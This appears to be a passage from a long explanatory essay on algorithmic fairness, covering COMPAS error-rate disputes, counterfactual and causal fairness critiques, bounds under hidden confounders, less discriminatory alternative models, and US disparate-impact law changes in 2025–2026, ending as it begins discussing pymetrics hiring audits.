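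*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) sets a minimum on the gaps in average score between groups when a score is calibrated. One gap is measured among people who have the outcome and the other among people who don't. Their weighted average must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. With COMPAS's 12-point difference in base rates and an average error of 0.4, that minimum would be 4.8 points. Halving the error would halve the minimum, so better prediction reduces the conflict.

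Other researchers have changed the problem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work from 2021 by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who calibrated the scores but equalised error rates only in the decisions based on them. They also identified exactly when such scores exist. The 2026 paper adds a model in which people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, so base rates are no longer fixed and a rule can achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive values. Defendants or job applicants may not respond in the way the model requires.

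### What evidence can settle

Several parts of the COMPAS dispute are factual. Researchers can test whether a score is calibrated and whether more information would make it more accurate. They can use surveys of crime victims to estimate how far arrest records misrepresent who commits crimes. They can also follow flagged defendants to find out how detention harms them and how much crime it prevents. The answers could change which fairness measure looks reasonable. If policing accounted for most of the difference in recorded base rates, the defence of COMPAS's unequal error rates would largely fail.

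Data cannot settle how many people a court should detain to prevent one violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel's 25% cut-off implies an answer of four. Data also cannot settle whether a group should bear the consequences of a higher base rate that past discrimination helped to cause. They accept that discrimination contributed, but think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for detecting the difference accurately. Someone who thinks the state should not add to a disadvantage it helped create could accept all their figures and still reject the single cut-off.

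The case for the single cut-off is stronger in decisions like diabetes screening, where doctors can verify the outcome and the same patient receives both the benefits and the harms. It is weaker in criminal justice, where the records are doubtful and a false positive harms the defendant while detention protects other people. Hiring is somewhere in between. An employer can check how well its recruits work but not how rejected applicants would have done, and its mistakes harm those applicants.

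A court can also make the choice of measure matter less by reducing the extra sentence a flag adds. By Chouldechova's formula, reducing it from 12 months to 6 would halve the 2.6-month gap without any change to COMPAS.

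## Can race or sex be treated as a cause, and can the causes be known?

The fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute use only people's groups, scores and outcomes, but causal criteria require more. Counterfactual fairness, for example, requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Some critics think "the same person with another race" is too unclear to base a test on. Others accept the idea but doubt anyone can find out what would have happened.

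### The argument that sex and race are not separate causes

A causal graph of Berkeley's admissions has arrows from sex to department choice and to the admission decision. To separate the direct effect of sex from its indirect effect through department choice, a researcher has to assume modularity, which means that one arrow can change while the rest of the graph stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption is false for sex and race.

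Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to religion. They argue that attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and accepting that the Pope is infallible are part of what Catholicism is, so the relation is constitutive. A causal graph would instead show these as effects, with arrows from "Catholic" to each. If modularity held in that graph, every Catholic could swap Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, and "Catholic" would still mean what it means today. Hydrogen is likewise part of what water is. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule doesn't reveal the effect of hydrogen on water, because what remains isn't water.

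They make the same argument about sex. Part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people steer women away from mathematics and associate the subject with men. A calculation that gives women the same department choices as men but changes nothing else about being a woman may therefore not describe anything real.

An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is being irrational and unkind, but nobody would pass a discrimination law about it. If society also pushed people with attached earlobes out of mathematics and into the humanities, earlobes would become a trait worth protecting. On this view, rejecting someone for their sex is a special kind of wrong because of such social patterns, which a causal graph lists as separate effects of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the distinction between direct and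 indirect effects has little moral basis.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) builds on this work and on Kohler-Hausmann's (2019) argument that the counterfactual model is the wrong way to detect discrimination in law and social science. Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of race. If race is a biological attribute, it is easy to imagine changing it, but scientists have discredited that view. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, it is hard to see how one person's race could change while their life stayed the same.

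Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask what a counterfactual should hold fixed. For example, someone might claim that a woman called Nora would have got into a university if she had not been Latina. Someone has to decide whether this other Nora has the same parents, neighbourhood and school, and the choice can make the claim true or false. Kasirzadeh and Smart don't reject every counterfactual, but they want designers to state which view of race they are using, whom they consulted and what they chose to hold constant.

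### Replies to the argument

One reply is to study perceived race instead of race. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues credit this idea to a 2011 paper by Greiner and Rubin in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). A researcher cannot change an applicant's race but can change what the person deciding perceives, by changing the name on the application or hiding the applicant's appearance. Kusner and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual fairness, also pointed to experiments on perceived race. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people disagree about what race is, and therefore about what someone perceives when they perceive it.

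That objection barely weakens a paired test, which can still show that a tool responded to a name, whatever race turns out to be. It applies more strongly to calling the result "the effect of race", and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise it against most interpretations of such studies. The bigger limit is that perceived race covers only what happens once the decision-maker sees the signal, and leaves out any earlier effect on schooling or work.

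The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defended causal analysis of discrimination on related grounds in 2022. Many experiments manipulate a signal of race rather than race itself, so they make sense even if nobody could change a person's race. This is a good defence of experiments, but it is less help to someone who draws a causal arrow from race to schooling, because there may be no single signal to change.

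The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed another solution in 2014, which was to reinterpret the estimate. Without supposing that anyone's race changes, researchers can ask how much of a racial gap would remain if the groups had, for instance, the same distribution of childhood income. For the screening tool, giving group B's applicants as much work experience as group A's would leave 1 point of the 12-point gap.

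Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that such a comparison does not necessarily show whether a practice discriminates in the world as it is. They are right, but an employer deciding whether to pay for training still needs to know what the training would achieve. The calculation also assumes a form of modularity, namely that the tool would treat experience the same way after many more people in B had it.

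The constitutive argument is therefore strongest against an auditor who splits a gap into direct and indirect parts and counts only the direct part as discrimination. It is weaker against experiments on signals and against forecasts of a remedy's effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead propose a diagram of the social facts that make up a category, but they don't apply it to an audit, and they accept that deciding which treatment is unfair would still require a moral theory.

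### How a hidden cause turns an estimate into a range

*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) points out that two people with different causal models can reach different conclusions about the same system, even if they use the same definition of fairness. The earlier applicant from group B scored 58 on a job test with a cut-off of 65. One auditor believes that belonging to B led to worse schooling, which lowered the applicant's score by 10 points, and so concludes that the rejection was unfair. Another believes that B's lower scores come from the region where most of B's families live, and that their group is not the reason they live there. This auditor concludes that the rejection was fair, because the applicant would have scored 58 even if they had not belonged to B.

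Records of where applicants grew up could help settle this disagreement. If nobody kept them, region is an unmeasured confounder, and the data fit both explanations.

The screening tool selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of people it would select if everyone had belonged to A. For A's own members, the answer is 50%. For B's members, it could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the hidden factor might help or hurt them by any amount. The same range applies to A's members if everyone had belonged to B.

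Everyone in A: between 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 0% = 25% and 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%

Everyone in B: between 0.5 × 38% + 0.5 × 0% = 19% and 0.5 × 38% + 0.5 × 100% = 69%

Effect of belonging to A: between 25 − 69 = −44 points and 75 − 19 = +56 points

The estimate of 12 points has become a range that includes large effects in both directions. More applicants would not narrow it, because the problem is missing information about each person. But if the auditor assumes that each group, had it been the other, would have been selected at a rate within 5 points of the other group's actual rate, the range shrinks to between 7 and 17 points. An auditor who reports only "12 points" has assumed that hidden factors make no difference.

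Even with full access to the tool, an auditor would know how it responds to every possible application, but not which application a person would have submitted if they had grown up in another group.

Rho and colleagues designed the method behind the earlier COMPAS ranges to handle hidden factors of any kind, such as a neighbourhood, an upbringing or a mixture of many things. They reduce the possibilities to check by proving that a simpler factor with a limited number of values can always replace the hidden one. If the hidden factor belongs to a connected set of four yes-or-no variables, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough. In a simulation with 50,000 records, where the true effects were known, the ranges contained them.

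Some of the resulting ranges exclude zero, so the direction of the effect is clear if the graph is right. Among women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two previous offences, being male would have raised the chance of a high COMPAS score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. Among women charged with a felony who had more than two previous offences, being male would have lowered the chance by between 2 and 41 points.

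These are 95% intervals, which leave out the most extreme results. Where the data do not determine the answer, the interval also depends on which hidden factors the method treats as likely at the start, and more data cannot fully remove that dependence. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest values instead when someone needs the worst case.

### How many individuals are worse off

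Even without hidden confounders, an auditor may be unable to say how many people a change of group would harm. Suppose there are none, so the tool really would select 50% of all applicants if they were all members of A and 38% if they were all members of B. Then at least 12% of applicants would be selected as members of A but rejected as members of B. The share could be as high as 50%, if the tool would reject as members of B everyone it would select as members of A. Nobody observes the same person growing up in both groups, so an auditor can't tell from the two rates how many people the tool would select in both cases.

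Extra information about applicants can narrow the range. Suppose half of each group applies for day shifts and half for night shifts.

| | Day shifts | Night shifts | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected as members of A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Selected as members of B | 70% | 6% | 38% |
| Lowest share who lose by belonging to B | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Highest share who lose by belonging to B | 30% | 10% | 20% |

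If the tool treated every day-shift applicant as a member of B, it would reject only 30% of them, so at most 30% can lose by being treated that way. Averaging the maximums for the two shifts lowers the overall maximum from 50% to 20%.

*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to estimate upper and lower limits for the share of people an intervention harms directly and the share it harms through a mediator. The paper tests the method on Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that randomly offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Moving improved adults' mental health on average, but the paper estimates that the offer worsened it for between 32% and 46% of adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty, or between 27% and 54% allowing for sampling error. The range for harm through neighbourhood poverty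 is 0% to 97%, which is too wide to be informative.

These ranges still depend on the assumption that there are no unmeasured confounders. The experiment assigned the vouchers at random, but families chose where to live, so the assumption could easily fail for neighbourhood poverty. The measure also counts any worsening, however slight, as harm. Yan and colleagues study harm to individuals from a policy, not unfairness between groups. An auditor who replaced the voucher with race would again face the conceptual objections to treating race as a cause.

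By contrast, auditors don't need a range for a change of name, because they can run the same application through the tool under both names.

### A different graph, a different result

The calculations so far start from a given causal graph. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, examined what happens when software infers the graph from data. They used records of 299 heart-failure patients and estimated the effect of gender on death. A medical expert helped them draw a benchmark graph with 27 links between variables. They then ran four graph-inference programs. The most successful program found 10 of the 27 links and added 3 that were not in the benchmark.

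The direct effect of gender was −6.88% with the benchmark graph and +3.17% with the graph from one of the programs. The indirect effect also changed sign, from −4.48% to +5.03%.

This reversal may be due to chance, since neither estimate of the direct effect was distinguishable from zero. Under the benchmark graph, the standard deviations of both effects exceeded 39%. The benchmark is also uncertain, because it came from a single expert and the medical literature, and it contains loops that standard causal methods do not allow.

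More worryingly, the program's graph turned every mediator into a confounder except ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. In a bias audit, this kind of change could determine who is held responsible for a disparity. An employer may have to justify a disparity that runs through work experience if experience is a mediator, but might dismiss the same disparity as "spurious" if the graph makes experience a confounder.

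### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

Much of this difficulty would disappear if an auditor could check counterfactual fairness by comparing selection rates. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, and give a proof in each direction.

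The first proof starts with a counterfactually fair tool. Its decisions depend only on background factors, such as talent, that are unrelated to group membership. Both groups therefore have the same mix of these factors, so the tool selects both groups at the same rate. Kusner and colleagues had already proved a version of this result in an appendix.

This proof fails if a confounder links the trait to the decision, which is how COMPAS could be counterfactually fair under Rho and colleagues' graph despite a 25-point racial gap in high scores. Without confounding, auditors have a simple test, because unequal selection rates are enough to show that a tool is not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) warns that in the Berkeley case this test is subject to Simpson's paradox, in which a gap in overall admission rates can vanish or reverse within departments.

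Only the proof in the other direction is disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter take any tool that selects people from each group at the same rate and declare its output to be the background factor. The tool then depends only on that factor, so it is counterfactually fair by construction.

Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, objects in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that calling a number a background factor does not make it a real cause. Silva's counterexample works with the job test. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 around averages of 60 in A and 50 in B. A new tool selects anyone who scores at least 5 points above their group's average. It selects 31% of each group, so demographic parity holds.

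The tool selects the applicant from B who scored 58, which is 8 points above average. Whether it would have selected them as a member of A depends on how closely a person's score in one group predicts the score they would have had in the other.

| Correlation between a person's two scores | Expected score as a member of A | Chance of selection as a member of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 45% |
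| 0 | 60 | 31% |

The tool is counterfactually fair only in the first row. All three rows would produce the same test scores and selection rates, and no experiment could distinguish them, because each person has only one of the two scores.

Silva is right that equal selection rates do not establish counterfactual fairness. The disagreement with Rosenblatt and Witter is narrower than the titles suggest, because they say that they chose their own causal model and acknowledge that the equivalence between demographic parity and counterfactual fairness can fail under someone else's. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* takes an intermediate position. Under its assumptions, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same value of a background factor, which the method recovers from the data. This requirement is stricter than equal overall rates,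 and it depends on recovering the right factor.

The objection does not undermine Rosenblatt and Witter's practical finding that two simple methods for equalising predictions did better than three causal methods on fairness, accuracy and speed, across law-school data and other datasets. The simple methods also preserved the order of people within each group, which the causal methods often changed. Silva disputes part of the comparison because one of the supposedly causal methods only removed the protected traits from the inputs.

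### When a causal criterion makes everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues accept causal criteria for the sake of argument and ask what would happen if a college used them. In their example, the college has 100,000 applicants for a limited number of places and knows each applicant's race and test score. Some people with a stake in its decisions care only about how many students graduate. Others also want more students from a disadvantaged group, but they disagree about how much that is worth.

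The researchers study several common causal criteria, including counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and a causal version of equalized odds. They prove that a policy satisfying any one of them is almost always worse for all of these people than some other policy the college could adopt. The alternative would result in more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

Counterfactual fairness has the most extreme result, because in this example it forces the college to hold a lottery. If the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance, the definition restricts everyone else's chances too. Had this applicant belonged to the other group, their schooling would have been different, and they might have had any test score. The definition requires their average chance across those scores to be 90% as well. Since nobody's chance is above 90%, every score in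 the other group must bring a 90% chance. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the applicant's own group, so everyone must have the same chance. If the college also considered age, and race had no influence on age, it could select people by age but still not by test score.

Admitting students by lottery can lead to fewer graduates and fewer students from one group than choosing strong applicants from each group. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for 100 places at a college. Strong applicants have an 80% chance of graduating and weaker ones 40%. Group A has 300 strong applicants and group B has 200. A lottery would admit about 50 people from B and produce about 60 graduates. If the college chose 45 strong applicants from A and 55 strong applicants from B, it would have more students from B and about 80 graduates.

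The proof assumes that everyone with a stake agrees about which applicants are stronger within each group and which are worth admitting at all. It also assumes that applicants' expected value to the college varies smoothly, without large clusters at a single value. "Almost every" is used in the technical sense that exceptions exist, but a randomly drawn case would have no chance of being one.

The lottery result also assumes that a change of race would alter people's scores in varied and unpredictable ways. If it added exactly 10 points to everyone's score, the college could set cut-offs 10 points apart and satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery, as in the first row of the job-test table. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely in practice, and they are probably right.

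A defender of causal criteria could reply that the theorem shows a better policy exists but not how much better it is, and a college might accept a tiny loss for a rule it considers fair. Someone may also value equal treatment for its own sake, as well as graduates and diversity. The better policies generally use a separate cut-off for each group, which the law may forbid, as US law does for job tests. The paper also shows that ordinary equalized odds has the same problem, so the result does not count against causal criteria alone.

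Nilforoshan and colleagues still want colleges to use causal reasoning to predict the consequences of a policy. The result is a strong reason not to train a system to satisfy one of these criteria exactly, but a much weaker reason not to measure causal effects in an audit, because an auditor who finds a large effect can investigate it without requiring it to be zero.

### What would settle these questions

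Experiments can show whether a tool responds to a name or an accent, but not whether career gaps are an effect of being a woman or part of what it means to be one. For an audit, it may be enough that the employer and its critics agree on which comparison matters. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's diagrams are to replace causal graphs, someone needs to test whether independent teams using them to audit the same real system reach the same verdict.

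Better records would remove some hidden confounders, and random assignment would deal with others. An employer could offer training to a random half of inexperienced applicants, then compare how often the tool selects each half when they reapply. Comparing estimates from several experts' graphs would show how much a result depends on the choice of graph. A dataset with many more than 299 patients would show whether the reversed signs were more than noise.

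No experiment can measure the correlation between the scores one person would have had in two groups, so any judgment that a system is counterfactually fair will always depend partly on an assumption. Researchers could more easily estimate how many graduates or good workers a real college or employer would lose under each causal criterion, and then ask the people affected whether they would accept that loss.

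## Is a disparity by itself a reason to change the system?

An employer may never learn for certain why its screening tool selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, but it still has to decide whether to keep using the tool. Since 1971, US employment law has handled such decisions through the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a gap can require the employer to justify the practice that produced it, but doesn't require the employer to equalise selection rates. The Trump administration considers the usual form of the doctrine unconstitutional and is withdrawing the rules that implement it.

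### Griggs and the three steps

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for many of its jobs. In 1960, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men, so the diploma rule alone had an impact ratio of about 0.35. Employees hired before the company introduced these requirements did the same jobs well without meeting them.

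The lower courts found that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) because neither of its job requirements was significantly related to doing the job. The Court held that Congress had directed Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

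Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion that attacks the usual reading of the doctrine, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
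3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

An applicant from group B could start with the tool's impact ratio of 0.76, but would also have to identify the practice responsible, such as the preference for work experience. If nobody can separate the parts of a decision process, Title VII lets a court treat the whole process as one practice, which could help an applicant challenging a model with hundreds of interacting inputs. The employer would then need evidence that experienced people do this warehouse job better.

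### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law applies a similar test in two steps. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The UK's Equality Act 2010 requires the rule to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The employer has to justify the rule, and courts consider less harmful alternatives when they decide whether it is necessary or proportionate.

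Claimants in UK discrimination cases don't have to explain why a gap between groups exists. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, required civil servants to pass a skills test before promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants could proceed without explaining the gap. In a case like this, a comparison of outcomes is enough to make the employer justify its test.

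### The case for making employers justify a gap

Supporters of the doctrine see a gap as a reason to check whether the selection criteria are justified. Charlotte Burrows chaired the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, from 2021 to 2025. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that under the law, the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She credits the doctrine with leading employers to replace arbitrary height and weight limits and unnecessary degree requirements.

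Her main example is a case the EEOC settled in 2021 with a trucking company that had rejected women because of a test it could not show was related to the job. Many of the women had already worked successfully as truck drivers. The test disadvantaged women and also made the company lose capable drivers, but an employer that never compares results by sex may have no reason to check a test like this.

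The same applies to an AI model, which may rely on a pattern in old data that no manager chose or would defend. Asking an employer to justify the pattern is a modest demand if the employer can replace the model at little cost, and the next example shows why it often can.

### Equally accurate tools with different gaps

Suppose the employer's developers train a second screening tool that treats group A exactly as the first one does but treats group B differently. In group B, 300 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable.

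| Group B | Current tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, selected | 240 | 255 |
| Suitable, rejected | 60 | 45 |
| Unsuitable, selected | 140 | 155 |
| Unsuitable, rejected | 560 | 545 |
| Correct decisions | 800 | 800 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 41% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Accuracy measures how many decisions are correct, regardless of who receives them. Developers make many choices that barely affect accuracy but can change who gets selected, such as which of two similar variables to include or which random numbers to start training from. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that developers can therefore often choose a fairer model without giving up accuracy. They also warn that whether an applicant is selected may depend on an arbitrary choice between equally good models.

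Simple arithmetic shows how much room there is. In group B:

number selected = 300 + wrong selections − wrong rejections

number of errors = wrong selections + wrong rejections

With 200 errors in group B, the tool can select anywhere from 100 to 500 people from that group. If it still selects half of group A, the impact ratio can be anywhere from 0.20 to 1.00. With 50 errors, the ratio can only be between 0.50 and 0.70. A ratio of 0.80 requires 400 selections from group B, and so at least 100 errors. Any tool that selects half of group A and is more than 90% accurate in group B would therefore fail the four-fifths rule.

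*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) shows that group sizes and base rates limit the possible combinations of accuracy and disparity, and that finding the best combination can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. Still, the paper gives evidence that these limits are weak, so a company willing to search has a reasonable chance of finding an improvement.

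Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) built such a search for consumer lending. Their program searches for the linear model with the smallest gap between groups that still meets the lender's limits on errors. It either produces a less discriminatory model or proves that no linear model within those limits is less discriminatory. Using real lending data, they found that ordinary models could discriminate unnecessarily in common situations. A proof that no alternative exists applies only to the type of model and the data used in the search, so a lender might still find one by using a different type of model or collecting better information.

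An improvement seen in old data may also disappear with new applicants. Even if the second tool's true impact ratio is 0.82, a new sample of 1,000 people from each group would give a ratio below 0.80 about three times in ten. Laufer and colleagues conclude that numbers alone cannot define a less discriminatory alternative, and that courts will need to judge what is reasonable.

Two equally accurate tools can also differ in their value to the employer. The second tool selects 30 more people from group B, 15 suitable and 15 unsuitable. If a bad hire costs more than a missed good one, the second tool is worse for the business.

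The employer may also have room for only 880 people, the number that the first tool selects. It could make room by rejecting 15 more suitable and 15 more unsuitable applicants from group A. The total number of mistakes of each kind would then be the same as before, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.87. But 15 suitable people in group A would lose their places, and opponents of the doctrine are concerned about people in their position.

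### The case against liability for effects

In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel starts from the principle that the US Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. It reasons that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, so employers are always at risk if they can be liable for effects alone. On this view, their safest response is to adjust decisions until outcomes match across groups, which means deciding by race. The Office argues that the government may not press employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government itself to do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in the Justice Department's announcement that the EEOC's approach "actually fosters the very discrimination its guidelines seek to address".

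The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, so the people who had earned promotion didn't get it. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had broken Title VII by acting on the candidates' race.

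The Office would have the EEOC keep the doctrine as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, but with three limits that make claims much harder to win. The table compares these limits with the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule.

| | Uniform Guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | If the overall process has an adverse impact, the employer looks for the part responsible | The applicant proves that a particular practice caused the gap, and that outside factors did not |
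| Justification | The employer usually needs a formal study of whether the test predicts or reflects good work | The employer needs only a reasonable link to a valid business purpose |
| Alternatives | The employer looks for them as part of its study | The applicant proves that one works equally well and costs no more |

Under the second limit, the Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and high-school diplomas are related to the job. Its complaint about the studies is fair. For a study of whether a procedure predicts good work, the Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation, and a small employer could hardly complete such a study without a specialist.

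Under the third, the second screening tool would probably not help an applicant. The Office says a claim should fail if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, and an employer could easily debate the cost of 15 extra unsuitable workers.

The causal test is harder to reconcile with *Griggs*. Black men in North Carolina had fewer diplomas largely because of segregated and unequal schools, which Duke Power did not run. If that schooling counted as an outside factor, the claim in *Griggs* would have failed at the first step. The Office suggests that the case was about probable intent, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. This account of the company's motives is plausible, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on them.

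The Office also considers it intentional discrimination to adopt a neutral practice in order to change the racial balance. On that view, an employer would be discriminating against people from group A if it chose the second tool for its better impact ratio and rejected some of them to make room. But Title VII can penalise an employer for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so there must be some lawful way to adopt one.

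*Ricci* suggests that an employer may have more freedom to address a disparity before it uses a test than after. The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. New Haven acted after candidates had studied for the exam and passed it. An employer that compares two models before anyone applies takes nothing from a particular person, but one that switches models after seeing who got through is in a weaker position.

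### The replies

Burrows replies that the Office has no evidence that the law forces employers to favor some groups. The law protects people of every race and sex, and it forbids only disparities that the employer cannot justify. She also objects to the Office's reliance on a 2026 voting rights decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, which concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district.

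*Ricci* offers some support for her view. The Court found that New Haven had no strong reason to expect to lose a disparate impact case, because a gap in pass rates would not have been enough to make the city liable if the exams were related to the job. The Office answers that the city acted on the basis of race anyway, which shows how strong the pressure to do so is even when liability is unlikely. If so, employers need clearer guidance on what counts as a justification, and withdrawing the Guidelines without a replacement would leave them with less guidance than they have now.

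### What the federal government has changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025 to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute, so the changes have come through agency rules and guidance.

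The EEOC withdrew its guidelines on affirmative action in the summer of 2026, and employers can no longer cite them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

The Uniform Guidelines are still in place. The EEOC sent its plan to withdraw them to the White House for review in October, Law360 reported. The agency planned to issue a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), but there was no sign of one by early December. The withdrawal would not bind the other agencies that apply the Guidelines. Employers still have to keep the records the Guidelines require. DirectEmployers (2026),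 an employers' association, reported in June that the White House had renewed that requirement until June 2029, although the EEOC plans to end it through a separate rule.

Credit rules have changed further. Since 1977, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had referred to an "effects test", which allowed claims against neutral lending policies with unequal effects. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists state attorneys general and members of Congress among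 the opponents.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May, arguing that the bureau had exceeded its authority. Lisa Rice, the alliance's president, called the rule "the deliberate dismantling of 50 years of legal jurisprudence" in a statement quoted by Good Morning America. Two of the other plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis, so they also have a commercial interest in the old rule.

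### Claims that remain

The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a new law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Rejected applicants can still sue employers under Title VII and win. However, employers will probably use the opinion's arguments in court, and judges may accept some of them. If the Guidelines are withdrawn, employers will lose an officially approved way to prove that a test is related to the job. National Law Review therefore advises them to keep their validation records.

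The opinion does not cover age discrimination, which falls under a different statute. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age claim against Workday, which makes hiring software, to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act since 2015, so mortgage lenders still face them regardless of what happens to the credit rule.

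States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The state's attorney general said the company had failed to test its AI lending model for disparate impact, and that the model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Employers and lenders that operate nationally may therefore have to keep checking for disparities even if federal agencies stop asking them to.

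### Evidence that bears on the dispute

Both sides make factual claims they have not tested. The Office supports its claim about racial decision-making with *Ricci*, judges' warnings and legal scholarship, but cites no measurements of how employers behave. Burrows's trucking case shows that employers sometimes use irrelevant tests, but not how common this is.

To find out, researchers could compare employers in states that actively enforce their own disparate impact laws with similar employers elsewhere, before and after federal enforcement ends. Suppose selection rates for Black applicants fall in the states without active enforcement of their own. If new recruits there also perform better on average, that would support the Office's view that employers had been choosing people by race. If performance stays the same or gets worse, the doctrine was more likely removing barriers that had nothing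 to do with the job. Private lawsuits would continue in both sets of states, so the comparison would probably understate the doctrine's full effect.

Researchers may not have the data they need if the EEOC ends employers' yearly workforce reports, as it has proposed. Credit has a similar problem. The new credit rule makes more difference to credit cards and car loans, where researchers would usually have to infer applicants' race, than to mortgages, where lenders record it and the Fair Housing Act still applies.

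## Does a passed audit show that the system is fair in use?

An employer that wants to avoid an unjustified disparity can have its hiring tool audited before using it. A pass shows that the tool met a particular test on a particular set of data at the time of the audit, but later applicants may fare differently. The best evidence on whether they do comes from pymetrics, a US company that builds hiring models. One outside team checked how the company built and tested its models, and another checked whom the models recommended.

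### The audit that pymetrics passed

Pymetrics screens applicants with online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a job, the company asks at least 50 people who already do the job to play the games, then trains the model to tell them apart from other players. Applicants who play like the people already in the job get high scores.

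Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a "bias group", which typically contains more than 10,000 past players who stated their sex and race. The company releases the model only if the impact ratio is above 0.8 both when the employer accepts the top 50% of scores and when it accepts only the top 30%.

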